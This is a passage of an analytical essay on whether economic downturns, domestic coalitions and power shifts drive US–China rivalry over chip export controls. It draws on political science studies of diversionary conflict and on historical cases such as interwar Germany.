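Some governments have more to lose from hostility than others. Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, attributes this to the coalitions that keep leaders in power. An internationalising coalition includes exporters, consumers and others who gain from foreign trade and investment. Its leaders want calm abroad, because a crisis frightens investors and drives up military spending. An inward-looking coalition draws on protected industries, state-owned firms, nationalists and the military. A foreign threat helps its leaders justify the tariffs and contracts that their supporters receive. Neighbouring governments also affect each other, because nationalists in one country can cite nationalism in the next to support their own case.

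Solingen (2014), in *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, applied this to the popular comparison between China and the Germany that went to war in 1914. An alliance of landowners, heavy industrialists and the military dominated Germany. Its members made a deal in 1900 that gave industry a bigger navy and promised landowners higher grain tariffs. The tariffs helped pay for the ships, so consumers bore much of the cost. Exporters and some bankers preferred lower tariffs and better relations with Britain, but they were divided and the Kaiser opposed them.

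Solingen thought China's leaders had built their power on the opposite arrangement:

| | Germany before 1914 | China around 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade as a share of output | 33% | 68% (2008) |
| Customs duties as a share of government revenue | About 47% | About 3% (2011) |
| Military share of central spending | More than 80% | 6–16% |
| Foreign direct investment | Negligible among the main rivals | Main source of foreign capital |

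She thought Chinese leaders still used nationalism, encouraging it when it was useful and restraining it when it threatened business, as when Xi called for calm after anti-Chinese riots in Vietnam in 2014. She considered a shift to inward-looking governments and war in East Asia unlikely but possible, and warned that an economic shock could reverse the balance between coalitions.

Later events have undercut part of this argument. Solingen read Xi's early promises to give markets a "decisive" role as a sign that the reformers were still winning, but a year later Beijing announced "Made in China 2025". By World Bank figures, trade has since fallen below 40% of Chinese output, and in 2023 foreign direct investment into China was at its lowest in about thirty years. The theory does predict that a less internationalised China would be more nationalistic and quarrelsome, which is roughly what happened,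 and her forecast about war has held so far.

Present-day China is a harder problem for Solingen because it fits neither type. Its trade surplus passed $1 trillion in 2025, so a great many Chinese firms and workers depend on foreign customers. But the government is also trying to replace imported chips and machinery. A coalition of exporters may want open markets for its goods without relying on foreign suppliers, and it could oppose war while supporting a costly technological contest. Solingen's internationalisers wanted access to both foreign technology and foreign markets, and in 2014 there was less reason to separate the two.

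The general idea has some support outside her own cases. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) treats changes in the groups that back a leader as a basic cause of rivalries ending. An economic crisis could then either ease a rivalry or prolong it. A crash that bankrupts protected industries might bring exporters to power, while one that destroys export markets might bring protected industries to power instead.

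### Powers that cut their commitments

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's "Graceful Decline?", a 2011 article in *International Security*, examines 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of great powers by economic size, whether or not it was in a crisis. In 11 to 15 of these cases, depending on how one classifies the unclear ones, the declining power retrenched, meaning that it cut spending, gave up distant commitments or passed burdens to allies. About 40% of the powers that retrenched later recovered their rank, and none of the others did.

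The last comparison is weak because so few powers refused to retrench, and those that refused may have been in worse difficulty to begin with. The main finding, that most declining states did retrench, is more useful. It counters the common view that they cannot cut back because interest groups protect every base and budget, or dare not because rivals would see weakness. It does not contradict Beckley, whose warning is about peaking powers.

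A country can retrench and still compete over technology, as Britain did before the First World War. Admiral John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904, cut less important commitments by scrapping more than 150 old ships and bringing others home from distant stations. Naval spending fell for several years, but Fisher used some of the savings to build HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete. Germany then started building its own dreadnoughts, and the naval race intensified.

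### When hostility costs little

Fisher's reforms suggest the main objection to this view, which is that hard times may reduce expensive forms of rivalry, such as building warships, but leave cheap ones, such as export controls, unaffected or even encourage them.

MacDonald and Parent's argument does the least to rule this out. A retrenching power looks for cheaper ways to defend its position, and denying chips to a rival is cheaper than keeping another fleet in the Pacific. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect such substitution, but their evidence concerns military commitments and alliances, so it doesn't show how often substitution happens.

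Clary's theory is also much weaker if it depends on savings, because ending an arms race frees money for the budget, while lifting an export ban frees almost none. A leader who needs money might therefore settle a border dispute and keep the ban. The argument works better if the rival offers something valuable, such as access to its market or supplies of rare earths, in exchange for relief from the controls. A crisis could then make the leader more willing to lift them. But officials and legislators who favour an existing control can act as veto players and resist its removal even if the leader wants a deal.

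In Davis and Pelc's account, restraint depends partly on whether the other side can retaliate. They studied import barriers, which almost any trading partner can answer with barriers of its own. For years, however, China had no equally damaging response to export controls on advanced chips. Once Beijing began to retaliate by using its control of rare earths, the risk became much more serious, and the US–China truce of 2025–26 followed. Their argument would imply more restraint between two countries that can hurt each other than between a supplier and a dependent customer. It would also imply less restraint over technology than over steel, since governments usually defend export controls on security grounds and WTO rules leave wide room for such claims.

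Solingen's theory gives the strongest reason to doubt that technology denial is cheap. Chip makers bear the loss, and their owners and workers belong to the internationalising coalition. A government that relies on their support should hesitate to impose bans. This restraint can weaken, though, because each ban leaves chip makers with less business to lose. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in China had a strong reason to fight the first restriction. If that share falls close to zero, it has less reason to fight the next one, though it may still lobby to get the market back.

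## The view that rivalry follows from power and technology

Many scholars of power politics would expect Washington and Beijing to compete over chips even if both economies were booming and moderates ran both governments. No authority stands above the two states to protect the weaker one, and some technologies could make one much stronger than the other. On this view, neither state can safely let the other have such a technology alone. Chatham House, a British think tank, saw the first Trump administration's quarrel with China in roughly this way, as part of a long race for economic and technological dominance. Trump himself complained mostly about the US trade deficit with China, which was $419 billion in goods in 2018.

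### Uneven growth

Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, gave the argument its best-known form in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He thought a state tries to change the international order when it expects to gain more than it would lose by trying. Growth makes the attempt easier, and countries grow at different rates. The leading state has to pay for its army and its commitments abroad, while its inventions spread to countries that never paid for the research. Eventually one of those countries is strong enough to demand rules that suit it better. Gilpin thought the leader might then attack the challenger while the leader still had the advantage. An export ban is a much milder way to try to weaken a challenger before it catches up.

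The Yale historian Paul Kennedy applied a similar idea to five centuries of history in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He traced shifts in military power to "differentials in growth rates and technological change". In his account, a country can get richer every year and still lose power if its rivals grow faster.

This view gives recessions a small role. Suppose the leader's economy is twice the size of the challenger's and grows 2% a year, while the challenger's grows 5%. The challenger catches up in about 24 years. If a recession cuts the leader's output by 2% in one year, and the leader never makes up the lost ground, the challenger catches up less than a year and a half sooner. But if the challenger's growth drops permanently to 3%, catching up takes about 71 years.

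A growth slowdown is therefore an important test of this theory. If American officials were worried about China's total output, its slowdown in the 2010s should have calmed them, but they began restricting its access to chips instead. A defender of the structural view can reply that China was still catching up in the technologies that mattered most. That may be true, but researchers then have to choose a measure of power before looking at the policy, because otherwise they could explain any policy by picking a measure that fits it.

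### What a rising state needs from abroad

*The innovation imperative* (Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim, 2018) explains why a rising state has to pursue foreign technology and why the leading state resists. Manoj Joshi, an Indian analyst, describes this imperative as a need to acquire and develop technology to overcome the obstacles middle-income countries face. A poor country can grow by moving farm workers into factories and paying them little. Once wages rise, cheaper countries take that work, while rich countries still make the more advanced goods. The rising state has to start making those goods too, and buying or copying existing technology is much quicker than reinventing it.

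China has tried most of the available ways to acquire foreign technology. Bradford, Li and Waxman's *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025) reports that Chinese investment in American technology companies peaked at $9.9 billion in 2015. That year the state-owned Tsinghua Unigroup offered to buy Micron, an American memory-chip maker. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* also describes smuggling, false statements about who will use a product, and the recruitment of foreign talent.

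American officials can object to the transfer of technology to China without thinking that China plans a war. Each transfer shrinks the lead that American firms profit from, and some of the technology may later end up in weapons, whatever the buyer intended. Before 2018, the US committee that reviews foreign takeovers had formally blocked only five deals, but Chinese companies now find it almost impossible to invest in American chip technology.

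The argument explains the direction of this change better than its timing. China had been rising for decades, and Washington had favoured economic engagement since the Clinton administration, as Bode, Ducci and Lee note in *Narrating and Practising the US–China “Tech War”* (2025). The best structural explanation for the delay is that China was too far behind to be a rival. By World Bank figures, its economy was about 12% as large as the American one in 2000 and a little over 60% in 2017. But the theory doesn't specify whether resistance should begin at 30%, 60% or 90%, so much of the timing may depend on a particular president or a change in public mood.

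### Dual use and bottlenecks

A government would gain little by refusing to sell a rival socks. Joseph Grieco, another American political scientist, proposed a formula in 1988 that helps to show why chips are different. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much it minds the partner gaining more.

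Suppose a chip sale is worth 2 to the seller's country and 10 to the buyer's. Then *U* is 2 − 8*k*, and the seller refuses if *k* is above 0.25. In a recession the seller needs the money more, so suppose *V*, the sale's value to the seller's country, rises to 3. The seller now refuses only if *k* is above about 0.43. A government with a *k* of 0.1 sells in both cases, and one with a *k* of 1 refuses in both. The recession changes the decision only for governments with a *k* between 0.25 and about 0.43.

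Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, raises *k* because the buyer might turn the product against the seller. A supply bottleneck raises *W* because the buyer can't get the product elsewhere. If the buyer could get almost the same chip from another country, *W* might be only 2.5, and even the government with a *k* of 1 would sell.

For today's weapons, the military case for withholding the best chips is weaker than it sounds. Bradford and colleagues note that a new iPhone might use 3-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean newer designs), while the latest American stealth fighter still has systems with 90-nanometre chips from about twenty years ago. Cutting China off from the newest chips would not ground its air force. But they report that China has used advanced American chip technology in work on hypersonic missiles, codes and surveillance, and military planners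 expect AI to matter much more in future. A government worried about a weapon that could appear in ten years has little reason to change its policy because of this year's growth figures.

Advanced chip production depends on a few companies. Bradford and colleagues cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced chips that American companies design. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to most of this supply chain.

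Using a bottleneck, a practice the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence", can also weaken it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the chip controls, argues that the practice drives customers to other suppliers. In Grieco's terms, *W* falls as the target finds substitutes, which weakens the case for another ban. The group also cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls cost the affected American companies $158 billion in stock-market value, against $18 billion for the Chinese targets. This comparison leaves out untargeted Chinese AI developers that could no longer get the chips they wanted, so it probably understates the harm to China. Even so, a government that cares about relative strength has to count its own firms' losses.

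### Ding's challenge

Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, agrees that technology can shift power between states but thinks the usual account gets the process wrong. In that account, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry (a "leading sector") and taking most of the profits before others learn to copy it. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) counts Gilpin, Paul Kennedy, and Andrew Kennedy and Lim among the scholars who have reasoned this way.

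Ding puts more weight on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. They raise productivity slowly, because firms have to redesign their work and train people. The first practical industrial dynamo, a machine for generating electricity, appeared in the 1870s, but electrification did not measurably raise overall productivity until about five decades later. Ding argues that using such a technology widely matters more than inventing it, so a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant laboratories.

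He tested this on three industrial revolutions. For each, he asked whether the economic gains came early or late, whether they went to the country that dominated innovation or the one that spread the technology best, and whether a few industries or many produced them. He argues that the background conditions and earlier scholarship favoured the leading-sector account in all three cases, so they should be a hard test of his own account.

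Ding's doctoral thesis attributes Britain's rise between 1780 and 1840 less to cotton, the usual explanation, than to iron, which went into machinery across many industries, and to Britain's large supply of skilled mechanics. France could get the machines but had too few people who could adapt and maintain them. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes this to interchangeable parts and the training of ordinary mechanical engineers. From 1960 to 2000, Japan did very well in the leading sectors, including semiconductors, but the United States used computers more widely, and Japan stopped catching up in the 1990s.

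Three cases are too few to rule out many other explanations. Japan's progress stalled just as its financial crash hit, and its ageing population would have slowed that progress anyway. General-purpose technologies are also easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. I still expect Ding to be right about productivity over several decades, because a country can hardly get richer from machines its firms don't know how to use.

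War is different because a state can win one with a narrow lead in a few weapons. The Internet Governance Project, which uses Ding's 2024 book to argue against chip controls, says the Biden administration thought of AI as something like the atomic bomb, which would give supreme power to whoever got it first. The group rejects the comparison. But some AI developers expect their systems to speed up AI research, which could make a small early lead grow, and none of Ding's three cases covers that situation. Companies also need chips to run a model for millions of users as well as to train it, so the spread of AI depends on chips too. Withholding them could therefore hurt China even if Ding is right.

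Ding's argument creates another problem for the structural view. If leaders race to be first because they hold a mistaken theory of power, then their beliefs are part of the cause. Leaders responding only to the balance of power would have trained engineers instead. Techno-nationalism, which emphasizes a nation's own control of key technologies, may help explain why they prefer the race.

### Which instruments each power can use

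Bradford and colleagues accept that threats and power explain why the United States and China compete over technology. They think these factors explain little about how each country competes, which depends on its laws and on relations between its government and companies.

| Power | What it can do most easily | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Impose export controls by presidential authority | Congress must fund subsidies; companies lobby against lost sales |
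| China | Direct state money to chosen firms; restrict mineral exports | Corruption; officials hide bad news from their superiors |
| European Union | Act through national governments | Powers split between Brussels and the member states |

In October 2022 the Biden administration issued sweeping chip controls without a vote in Congress, because earlier laws had given the president that power. The subsidies in the CHIPS Act were much harder to get. Republicans tried to tie them to other spending decisions, Democrats added conditions on child care and workforce diversity, and members of both houses wanted factories in their own districts. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, said that China "has a CHIPS Act every year".

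China's main chip investment fund dates from 2014, and in 2024 the government added a new phase worth $47.5 billion. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and six state-owned banks also invested. Perry World House's *Engineering Competition* explains that Chinese law gives companies little room to refuse the government, since it obliges them to support national security measures. After China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023, its recorded exports of both metals to the United States fell to zero. But easy money also encourages corruption. Tsinghua Unigroup went bankrupt in 2021, and the next year the authorities investigated three of its executives for corruption.

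Europe controls the best chipmaking machines, but the Dutch government decides on licences for ASML, and other member states have their own interests in trade with China. Bradford and colleagues expect Europe to keep relying mainly on national measures while trying to build a common strategy. *Techno-Federalism* (2025) makes a related point about the United States and China, where local governments and markets also shape policies that outsiders tend to attribute to the national government.

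These institutions usually outlast recessions and elections, so they can explain some differences that economic crisis and nationalism cannot. If both countries became equally alarmed, the US government would probably respond with a licensing rule and the Chinese government with an investment fund.

Bradford and colleagues also hope that domestic constraints, especially corporate lobbying, will slow the contest. Lobbying has sometimes had this effect. In 2022, business groups opposed a broad bill to screen American investment abroad, and President Biden's order the next year was much narrower. But companies also lobby for restrictions. The Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, says Micron has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to get allies to join tighter limits on chipmaking technology. Chinese memory-chip makers need that technology to compete with Micron.

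### What would count against the structural view

A sensible version of the view leaves the timing and form of policy to domestic politics, including whether a control arrives before or after an election and whether a government chooses a subsidy or a ban. It also allows for exemptions. In May 2025 Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff brokered a deal to lift chip restrictions on a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* reports that, around the same time, an investment firm with the same chairman as the technology company bought $2 billion of a digital currency from a venture whose founders include Witkoff, Trump and their sons. The timing does not prove a connection. Whether or not there was one, the balance of power between the United States and China did not require this deal.

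The view's clearest prediction is that restrictions will survive changes of government, and they partly have. The first Trump administration restricted Huawei, and Biden went much further. The Hinrich Foundation's *The need for alliances in US tech denial strategy* (June 2025) forecast that technology denial would remain a pillar of American policy whoever was in the White House. This continuity would be better evidence for the view if the two parties disagreed about China. Both are hostile to it, so shared nationalism could also explain the continuity.

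It would count against the view if a state loosened controls on a technology while its rival's capability was growing, unless the rival could already make an equally good product, because then the sale would add little to its strength. The second Trump administration did something close to this. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) observes that the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in the same summer that it published an AI plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". In December 2025 the administration dropped its presumption of refusing licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip that most analysts thought better than anything Chinese firms could then make in quantity.

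Structural theorists have some explanations for the new policy on chip sales to China. According to Tech Policy Press, the policy capped these sales at half the volume of domestic US sales, attached a 25% tariff, and kept Nvidia's newest chips off limits. China had also shown that it could retaliate with rare earths, which changed the balance of power. Nvidia's chief executive argued that selling to China would keep American technology at the centre of the market. But if selling chips and withholding them both count as pursuing power, the theory no longer predicts which a government will do.

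In early 2026, the US administration was relaxing its licence policy while members of Congress were promoting bills to tighten controls on chips, rented computing and manufacturing equipment. Both faced the same balance of power with China, so that balance can't explain why they disagreed.

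## Do downturns make states more hostile? The statistical studies

If the balance of power does not determine the timing of policy, trouble at home might help explain it. Political scientists have studied for decades whether states with weak economies or restless populations start more disputes than other states. Their results conflict, and almost none concern technology. But these studies compare states in trouble with states that were doing well, which Beckley's study of slowing powers does not.

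### How the studies work

Most of these studies use a table with one row for each pair of states in each year, though many use two, so that each state can be recorded as starting a dispute. For 1982, one row would record whether Argentina began a dispute with Britain, and another whether Britain began one with Argentina. Argentina's row would also hold its growth rate or its number of riots, usually from the year before, because a dispute in 1982 can't have caused riots in 1981. Other columns cover other things that might affect whether a dispute begins, such as distance, relative strength, type of government and the years since the two states last clashed.

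The studies usually measure hostility by militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. This includes sending warships into contested waters but not banning exports.

Researchers then estimate how each factor changes the odds of a dispute, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The standard method, logistic regression, assumes that

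ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …,

where *p* is the probability of a dispute and each *x* is a factor such as growth. One more unit of *x*₁ multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*₁.

Zhang's *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis* (2024) applied this method to pairs of states that were already arguing over territory, sea or a river between 1962 and 2001, using data from Mitchell and Thyne's *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior*. Such pairs make sense because a leader who wants a foreign quarrel needs something to quarrel about. A state started a militarized dispute in 343 of the 5,780 rows of data, or 5.93%.

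Zhang expected the danger to be greatest when unrest was moderate, because a leader facing a few strikes can make concessions or send in the police, while one facing a revolution needs the army at home. Zhang found no clear link between unrest and disputes when assuming that each extra event of unrest had the same effect. When the effect was allowed to vary with the level of unrest, there was a clear link, with the risk of a dispute rising until a country had about 40 events in a year and then falling.

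Zhang also tested three kinds of unrest separately. Only unrest within the elite, measured by purges and government crises, was associated with more disputes, with a coefficient of 0.1192 per event. Demonstrations, strikes and riots had no clear effect, and neither did guerrilla wars, assassinations and revolutions.

To see how large that is, take the average probability of 5.93% as a starting point:

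- The odds are 0.0593 / 0.9407, or 0.0630.
- One more purge or government crisis multiplies them by *e*^0.1192, or 1.127, which gives 0.0710.
- Converted back, the probability is 0.0710 / 1.0710, or 6.63%.

One episode of elite unrest therefore adds about 0.7 percentage points to the probability of a dispute, or one extra dispute in roughly 140 rows of data. Seven episodes in the same year would more than double the probability, from 5.9% to 12.7%. Zhang's text describes the effect of seven episodes as a 40% increase, which would raise the probability to only about 8.3% and does not match the published coefficient. In the same model, the probability falls from 5.9% to 4.1% if both states are democracies.

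The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% range for the effect of one episode runs from 5.8% to 7.6%, so it includes the possibility of no effect. Zhang counts the result as statistically significant based on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. Neither this result nor the curve would be significant at the usual 5% level in a stricter two-sided test.

Purges are also an ambiguous measure of a leader's weakness. A leader may purge rivals because he fears them or because he has become strong enough to remove them, and observers have read Xi Jinping's dismissals of senior generals both ways. The theory that moderate unrest is the most dangerous kind is plausible, but these data support it only weakly.

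### Growth may be the greater danger

Oneal and Tir (2006), in *Does the diversionary use of force threaten the democratic peace?*, studied disputes from 1921 to 2001. The democratic peace is the finding that democracies hardly ever go to war with each other. If elected leaders started disputes whenever economic growth was poor, a long depression might end that peace.

Oneal and Tir found that low growth made democracies more likely to start disputes but had no such effect on autocracies. This fits diversionary theory, since voters can remove a leader for a bad economy more easily than subjects can remove a dictator. But growth was rarely low enough for the effect to cancel the democratic peace. Their result suggests that an American recession matters more to the present contest than a Chinese one. The United States and China also lack the protection of a shared democratic system, so an American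 president who wants a quarrel faces less restraint.

In *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, the political scientist Charles Boehmer (2010) used a worldwide sample from 1875 to 1999 and found that growth, not slowdown, raised the risk of violent conflict. He argues that several years of growth make leaders more determined, so they answer threats with force instead of backing down, and disputes that might have ended peacefully turn deadly. Growth in military spending did not have the same effect, which suggests that confidence mattered more than buying weapons.

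In *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, Boehmer and Sacko (2023) extended the argument from leaders to the public. They think sustained growth makes both too optimistic about using force. They also found that trade and democracy made war less likely, so a growing state with many trading partners might remain peaceful.

Boehmer's results are a serious problem for the claim that slowing powers are the most dangerous, because he tested slowdowns across many countries and found no such effect. They don't refute it, since most countries never become great powers and Beckley's argument is about slowdowns that follow a long boom. A study that averages growth over several years can also misclassify these slowdowns. If an economy grows 10% a year for eight years and 5% for the next two, its ten-year average is still 9%, so the study would count it as fast-growing just when Beckley thinks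 its leaders begin to panic.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change a group's prospects while keeping everything else the same. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, paid 296 students at a Chinese university to play a game between a rising and an established power. In each of 21 rounds, a pair split a sum of money equally if neither player challenged the other. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the money, cost the challenger a further 1%, and divided the rest according to strength. The established power's share of the strength fell from 80% at the start of the game to 20% at the end.

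The money grew from round to round for some pairs, shrank for others, and stayed the same for the rest. Purely selfish players should have challenged at the same times in all three versions. But conflict broke out in 58% of rounds when the money was growing, 68% when it was constant, and 74% when it was shrinking.

This seems to contradict Boehmer, but part of the difference may come from the size of the prize. The shrinking version began with 30,000 tokens to divide, and the established player could gain 6,300 by challenging at once. The growing version began with 10,000, and the same move could gain only 2,100. The established player may therefore have challenged out of greed rather than worry about the future. The rising player's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it challenged less in the growing version even near the end, when the prize was largest. Rising players may have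 held back there because fewer of their opponents had attacked them earlier.

The shrinking sum also resembles a worldwide downturn, because both players become poorer. Davis and Pelc found that governments became more cautious about trade barriers in such downturns. The students had no voters, armies or trade to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Washington and Beijing would behave. Jiang and colleagues also surveyed 813 Americans, who thought conflict with China more likely if the world economy did badly. The survey shows what the public expects but can't show what governments do.

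### Leaders who fear for their jobs

In diversionary theory, a bad economy matters mainly because it threatens a leader's position. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, therefore studied leaders instead of pairs of states. Their data cover 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, and show for each year whether a leader started an international crisis and whether that leader lost office.

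Cause and effect are hard to separate because fear of losing office may lead to a crisis, but a crisis can also lead to a leader's removal. Chiozza and Goemans first estimated each leader's risk of losing office from background facts, then tested whether the estimated risk was correlated with starting crises. This method requires some facts that affect job security but don't directly affect crises, and they used the leader's age and how long leaders in that country usually lasted. Age is a questionable choice because older leaders may treat foreign threats differently for reasons unrelated to job security.

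They found the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk. Both probabilities were small, and an average leader had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in a given year. If a secure leader had a 1.5% annual chance and an insecure one 0.5%, their chances over four years would be about 6% and 2%.

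Winning a conflict helped leaders keep their jobs, which is a premise of the "gambling for resurrection" argument. But leaders in danger of losing their jobs were less likely to start a crisis, perhaps because they doubted they would win or were too busy with opponents at home.

The same study helps explain why growth has such inconsistent effects. Chiozza and Goemans, who measured growth through energy use per person, found that faster growth made leaders more secure, and that secure leaders started more crises. Apart from this, faster growth made crises less likely. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a simpler study would have found that growth made no difference.

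Term limits offer another way to test whether leaders start conflicts for electoral reasons. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler et al., 2013) examined 48 democracies with term limits. Recessions made conflict more likely only when the leader could still run again, as diversionary theory predicts. However, leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts overall. The prospect of re-election may therefore make leaders more cautious about conflict in normal times but more willing to start one in a recession. Trump cannot run again, so by these results a recession in his second term should not make him more combative, though he may already be freer to take risks.

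### Rivals who keep quiet

If rival states expect a troubled leader to pick a quarrel as a diversion, they can avoid giving the leader an excuse. Political scientists call this strategic avoidance, and it could hide the behaviour that the statistical studies are meant to detect. Suppose rivals know that a president would seize on any provocation during a recession. If they avoid provoking the president and no dispute occurs, a researcher may wrongly conclude that recessions have no effect.

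*Domestic Political Vulnerability and International Disputes* tested the general pattern in 18 advanced democracies from 1952 to 1988. Economic decline and approaching elections had no consistent effect on how aggressively these countries behaved. But other states made fewer demands on politically vulnerable leaders, which is consistent with strategic avoidance.

*Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force* (2005) examined rivals of the United States more closely. It used lists of what governments said and did to each other, which include friendly and hostile acts too small to count as military disputes. The results gave "qualified support" to the idea that likely targets cooperate more when the American economy is weak.

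Strategic avoidance may also account for some of Chiozza and Goemans' result. Their data describe only the leader and his own country, so we can't tell from them whether an insecure leader wanted peace or had rivals who gave him no opportunity for conflict. Yet China's behaviour after 2008 is hard to reconcile with avoidance. The American economy was in its worst condition for decades, and many analysts say Beijing's policy in nearby seas became more assertive at about that time. Beijing may have thought Washington was too weak or too busy to respond, in which case the crisis encouraged a rival instead of making it cautious.

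Troubled leaders may avoid their rivals too. Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* summarises a 2017 article by the political scientist K. Haynes, who asked which countries leaders target during domestic unrest. Leaders tended to avoid traditional enemies and choose more powerful opponents, contrary to the common assumption that they target hated rivals. Haynes concludes that these leaders want to look competent, since even a small success against a strong country is impressive. If this holds for great powers, an American president in trouble has little reason to single out China, while China's leaders might gain from standing up to the stronger United States.

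### Two cases that should have been easy

Statistical averages can miss a cause that matters in only a few cases. In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore examined Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, two cases where diversion should be easiest to find. He found surprisingly little support for the theory in either case, which suggests that unrest at home is less likely to explain wars where the signs of diversion are weaker.

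The order of events is a reason to be cautious about attributing these invasions to domestic problems. Argentina's invasion fleet sailed for the Falklands on 28 March 1982, so the large protest against the military government on 30 March, three days before the landing, can't have prompted its departure. Turkey invaded Cyprus five days after a coup there backed by Greece's military government, and the coup gave Ankara a reason to act whatever was happening at home.

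Neither sequence rules out a domestic motive. Argentina had been in economic trouble well before the protest, and its rulers knew that a popular cause would help them. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino 2019) reinterprets the decision through prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. On such an account, the leaders of a declining country may gamble to avoid losses, even if they don't expect the public to rally behind them.

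Case studies of China have reached the opposite conclusion. Zhang cites a 2005 study by Fravel of China's territorial disputes since 1949, in which insecurity at home made Beijing more willing to compromise with its neighbours. A government facing unrest near a border may need the neighbour's help to control it. This reason to compromise applies less to a contest over chips, since American cooperation on semiconductors would not help Beijing put down a revolt.

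### Why the answers differ

Some of these disagreements arise because studies use one word for different kinds of trouble. A president may lose the next election because of a recession, while a decade of slower growth may worry planners without putting any official's job at risk. Researchers also use inflation, unemployment, strikes or a president's approval rating, and these need not move together. Approval can mean support from the whole country or from the president's own party. Morgan and Bickers, whose 1992 study Zhang describes, argued that presidents turn to force when they lose support within their own party, and found evidence of this for 1953 to 1976. In their account, a president could be unpopular nationally and feel no such pressure.

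The results also depend on which countries are studied. Zhang thinks the evidence for diversion is robust among major powers, which have the means to use force far from home, but mixed when researchers add smaller states. However, much of the major-power evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and even the American results conflict. Zhang reports that Russett found more American uses of force during downturns in a 1990 study, while Meernik and Waterman found almost no link between domestic politics and the use of force from 1953 to 1988. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945, and several coincided with wars or oil shocks, so a few cases can decide the result.

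Starting a dispute and escalating one are also different decisions. Oneal and Tir's findings suggest that low growth might tempt an elected leader to send a warship, while Boehmer argues that years of strong growth might make a government refuse to withdraw once shots have been fired. Both can be true, in which case small confrontations would be more common when growth is low, and confrontations would be deadlier after years of strong growth.

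Researchers can also find patterns by chance. If a researcher tests 20 independent measures of domestic trouble, none of which has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers in this field have many measures to choose from, and journals tend to prefer positive results. An effect that appears with one measure but not with a similar one therefore deserves little confidence.

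Together, the studies don't support a general rule that downturns make states aggressive. The evidence for diversion is strongest for elected leaders who can still win another term, and even for them the effect seems modest. The evidence that secure leaders and growing countries are dangerous is at least as strong.

### What dispute data leave out

Almost none of this research measures technology policy. A government can respond to trouble at home with a tariff, an export ban or an angry speech instead of military action, and political scientists call this foreign policy substitutability. If Gartzke is right that economic tools can replace military ones, diversionary theory could explain export controls even if it doesn't explain military disputes.

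A country can't escape export controls just by avoiding provocation, because another government can restrict sales of its own technology at any time. Strategic avoidance should therefore hide the effect of domestic politics less in chip controls than in military disputes.

The closest statistical evidence is Davis and Pelc's work on import barriers. But governments use import barriers mainly to protect domestic firms, while export controls reduce those firms' sales, so firms that lobby for import barriers may lobby against export controls.

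A direct test would count new export controls and licence refusals, then check whether they rose after recessions or before elections. Comparing pairs of states would be difficult because only a few countries control technology that others cannot easily replace. Researchers could instead follow Washington and Beijing month by month, which would give 120 observations in ten years. But many of those observations would not be independent, since one control can lead to retaliation and then another control. The United States would also have only five congressional elections and perhaps one recession in that time.

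## Depression, Sputnik and the Soviet slump

Individual cases can show what governments did about technology when their economies faltered. Germany and Japan in the 1930s, the United States after Sputnik and the Soviet Union in the 1980s all faced economic trouble and technological competition at about the same time. The order of events in each case helps to separate the effects of economic trouble from those of competition.

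### German fuel from coal

World trade lost about two-thirds of its value between 1929 and 1933. The American tariff of 1930 was only one cause, since falling prices and failing banks would have cut trade anyway. Britain began favoring trade within its empire in 1932, and other countries rationed foreign currency. Germany needed exports to pay for imported food, oil and ore, and by early 1932 it had about 6 million people out of work. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932.

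The Depression nearly ended the production of petrol from coal, a technology that Germany later relied on for self-sufficiency. The chemical company IG Farben had begun making this petrol at Leuna in 1927 by treating coal with hydrogen under high pressure, when many experts expected oil to run short. Then demand collapsed, drillers found a huge oilfield in East Texas, and imported petrol became far cheaper than Leuna's. The company considered closing the plant. In December 1933 the new Nazi government rescued the plant with a contract that guaranteed a price covering its costs plus a profit.

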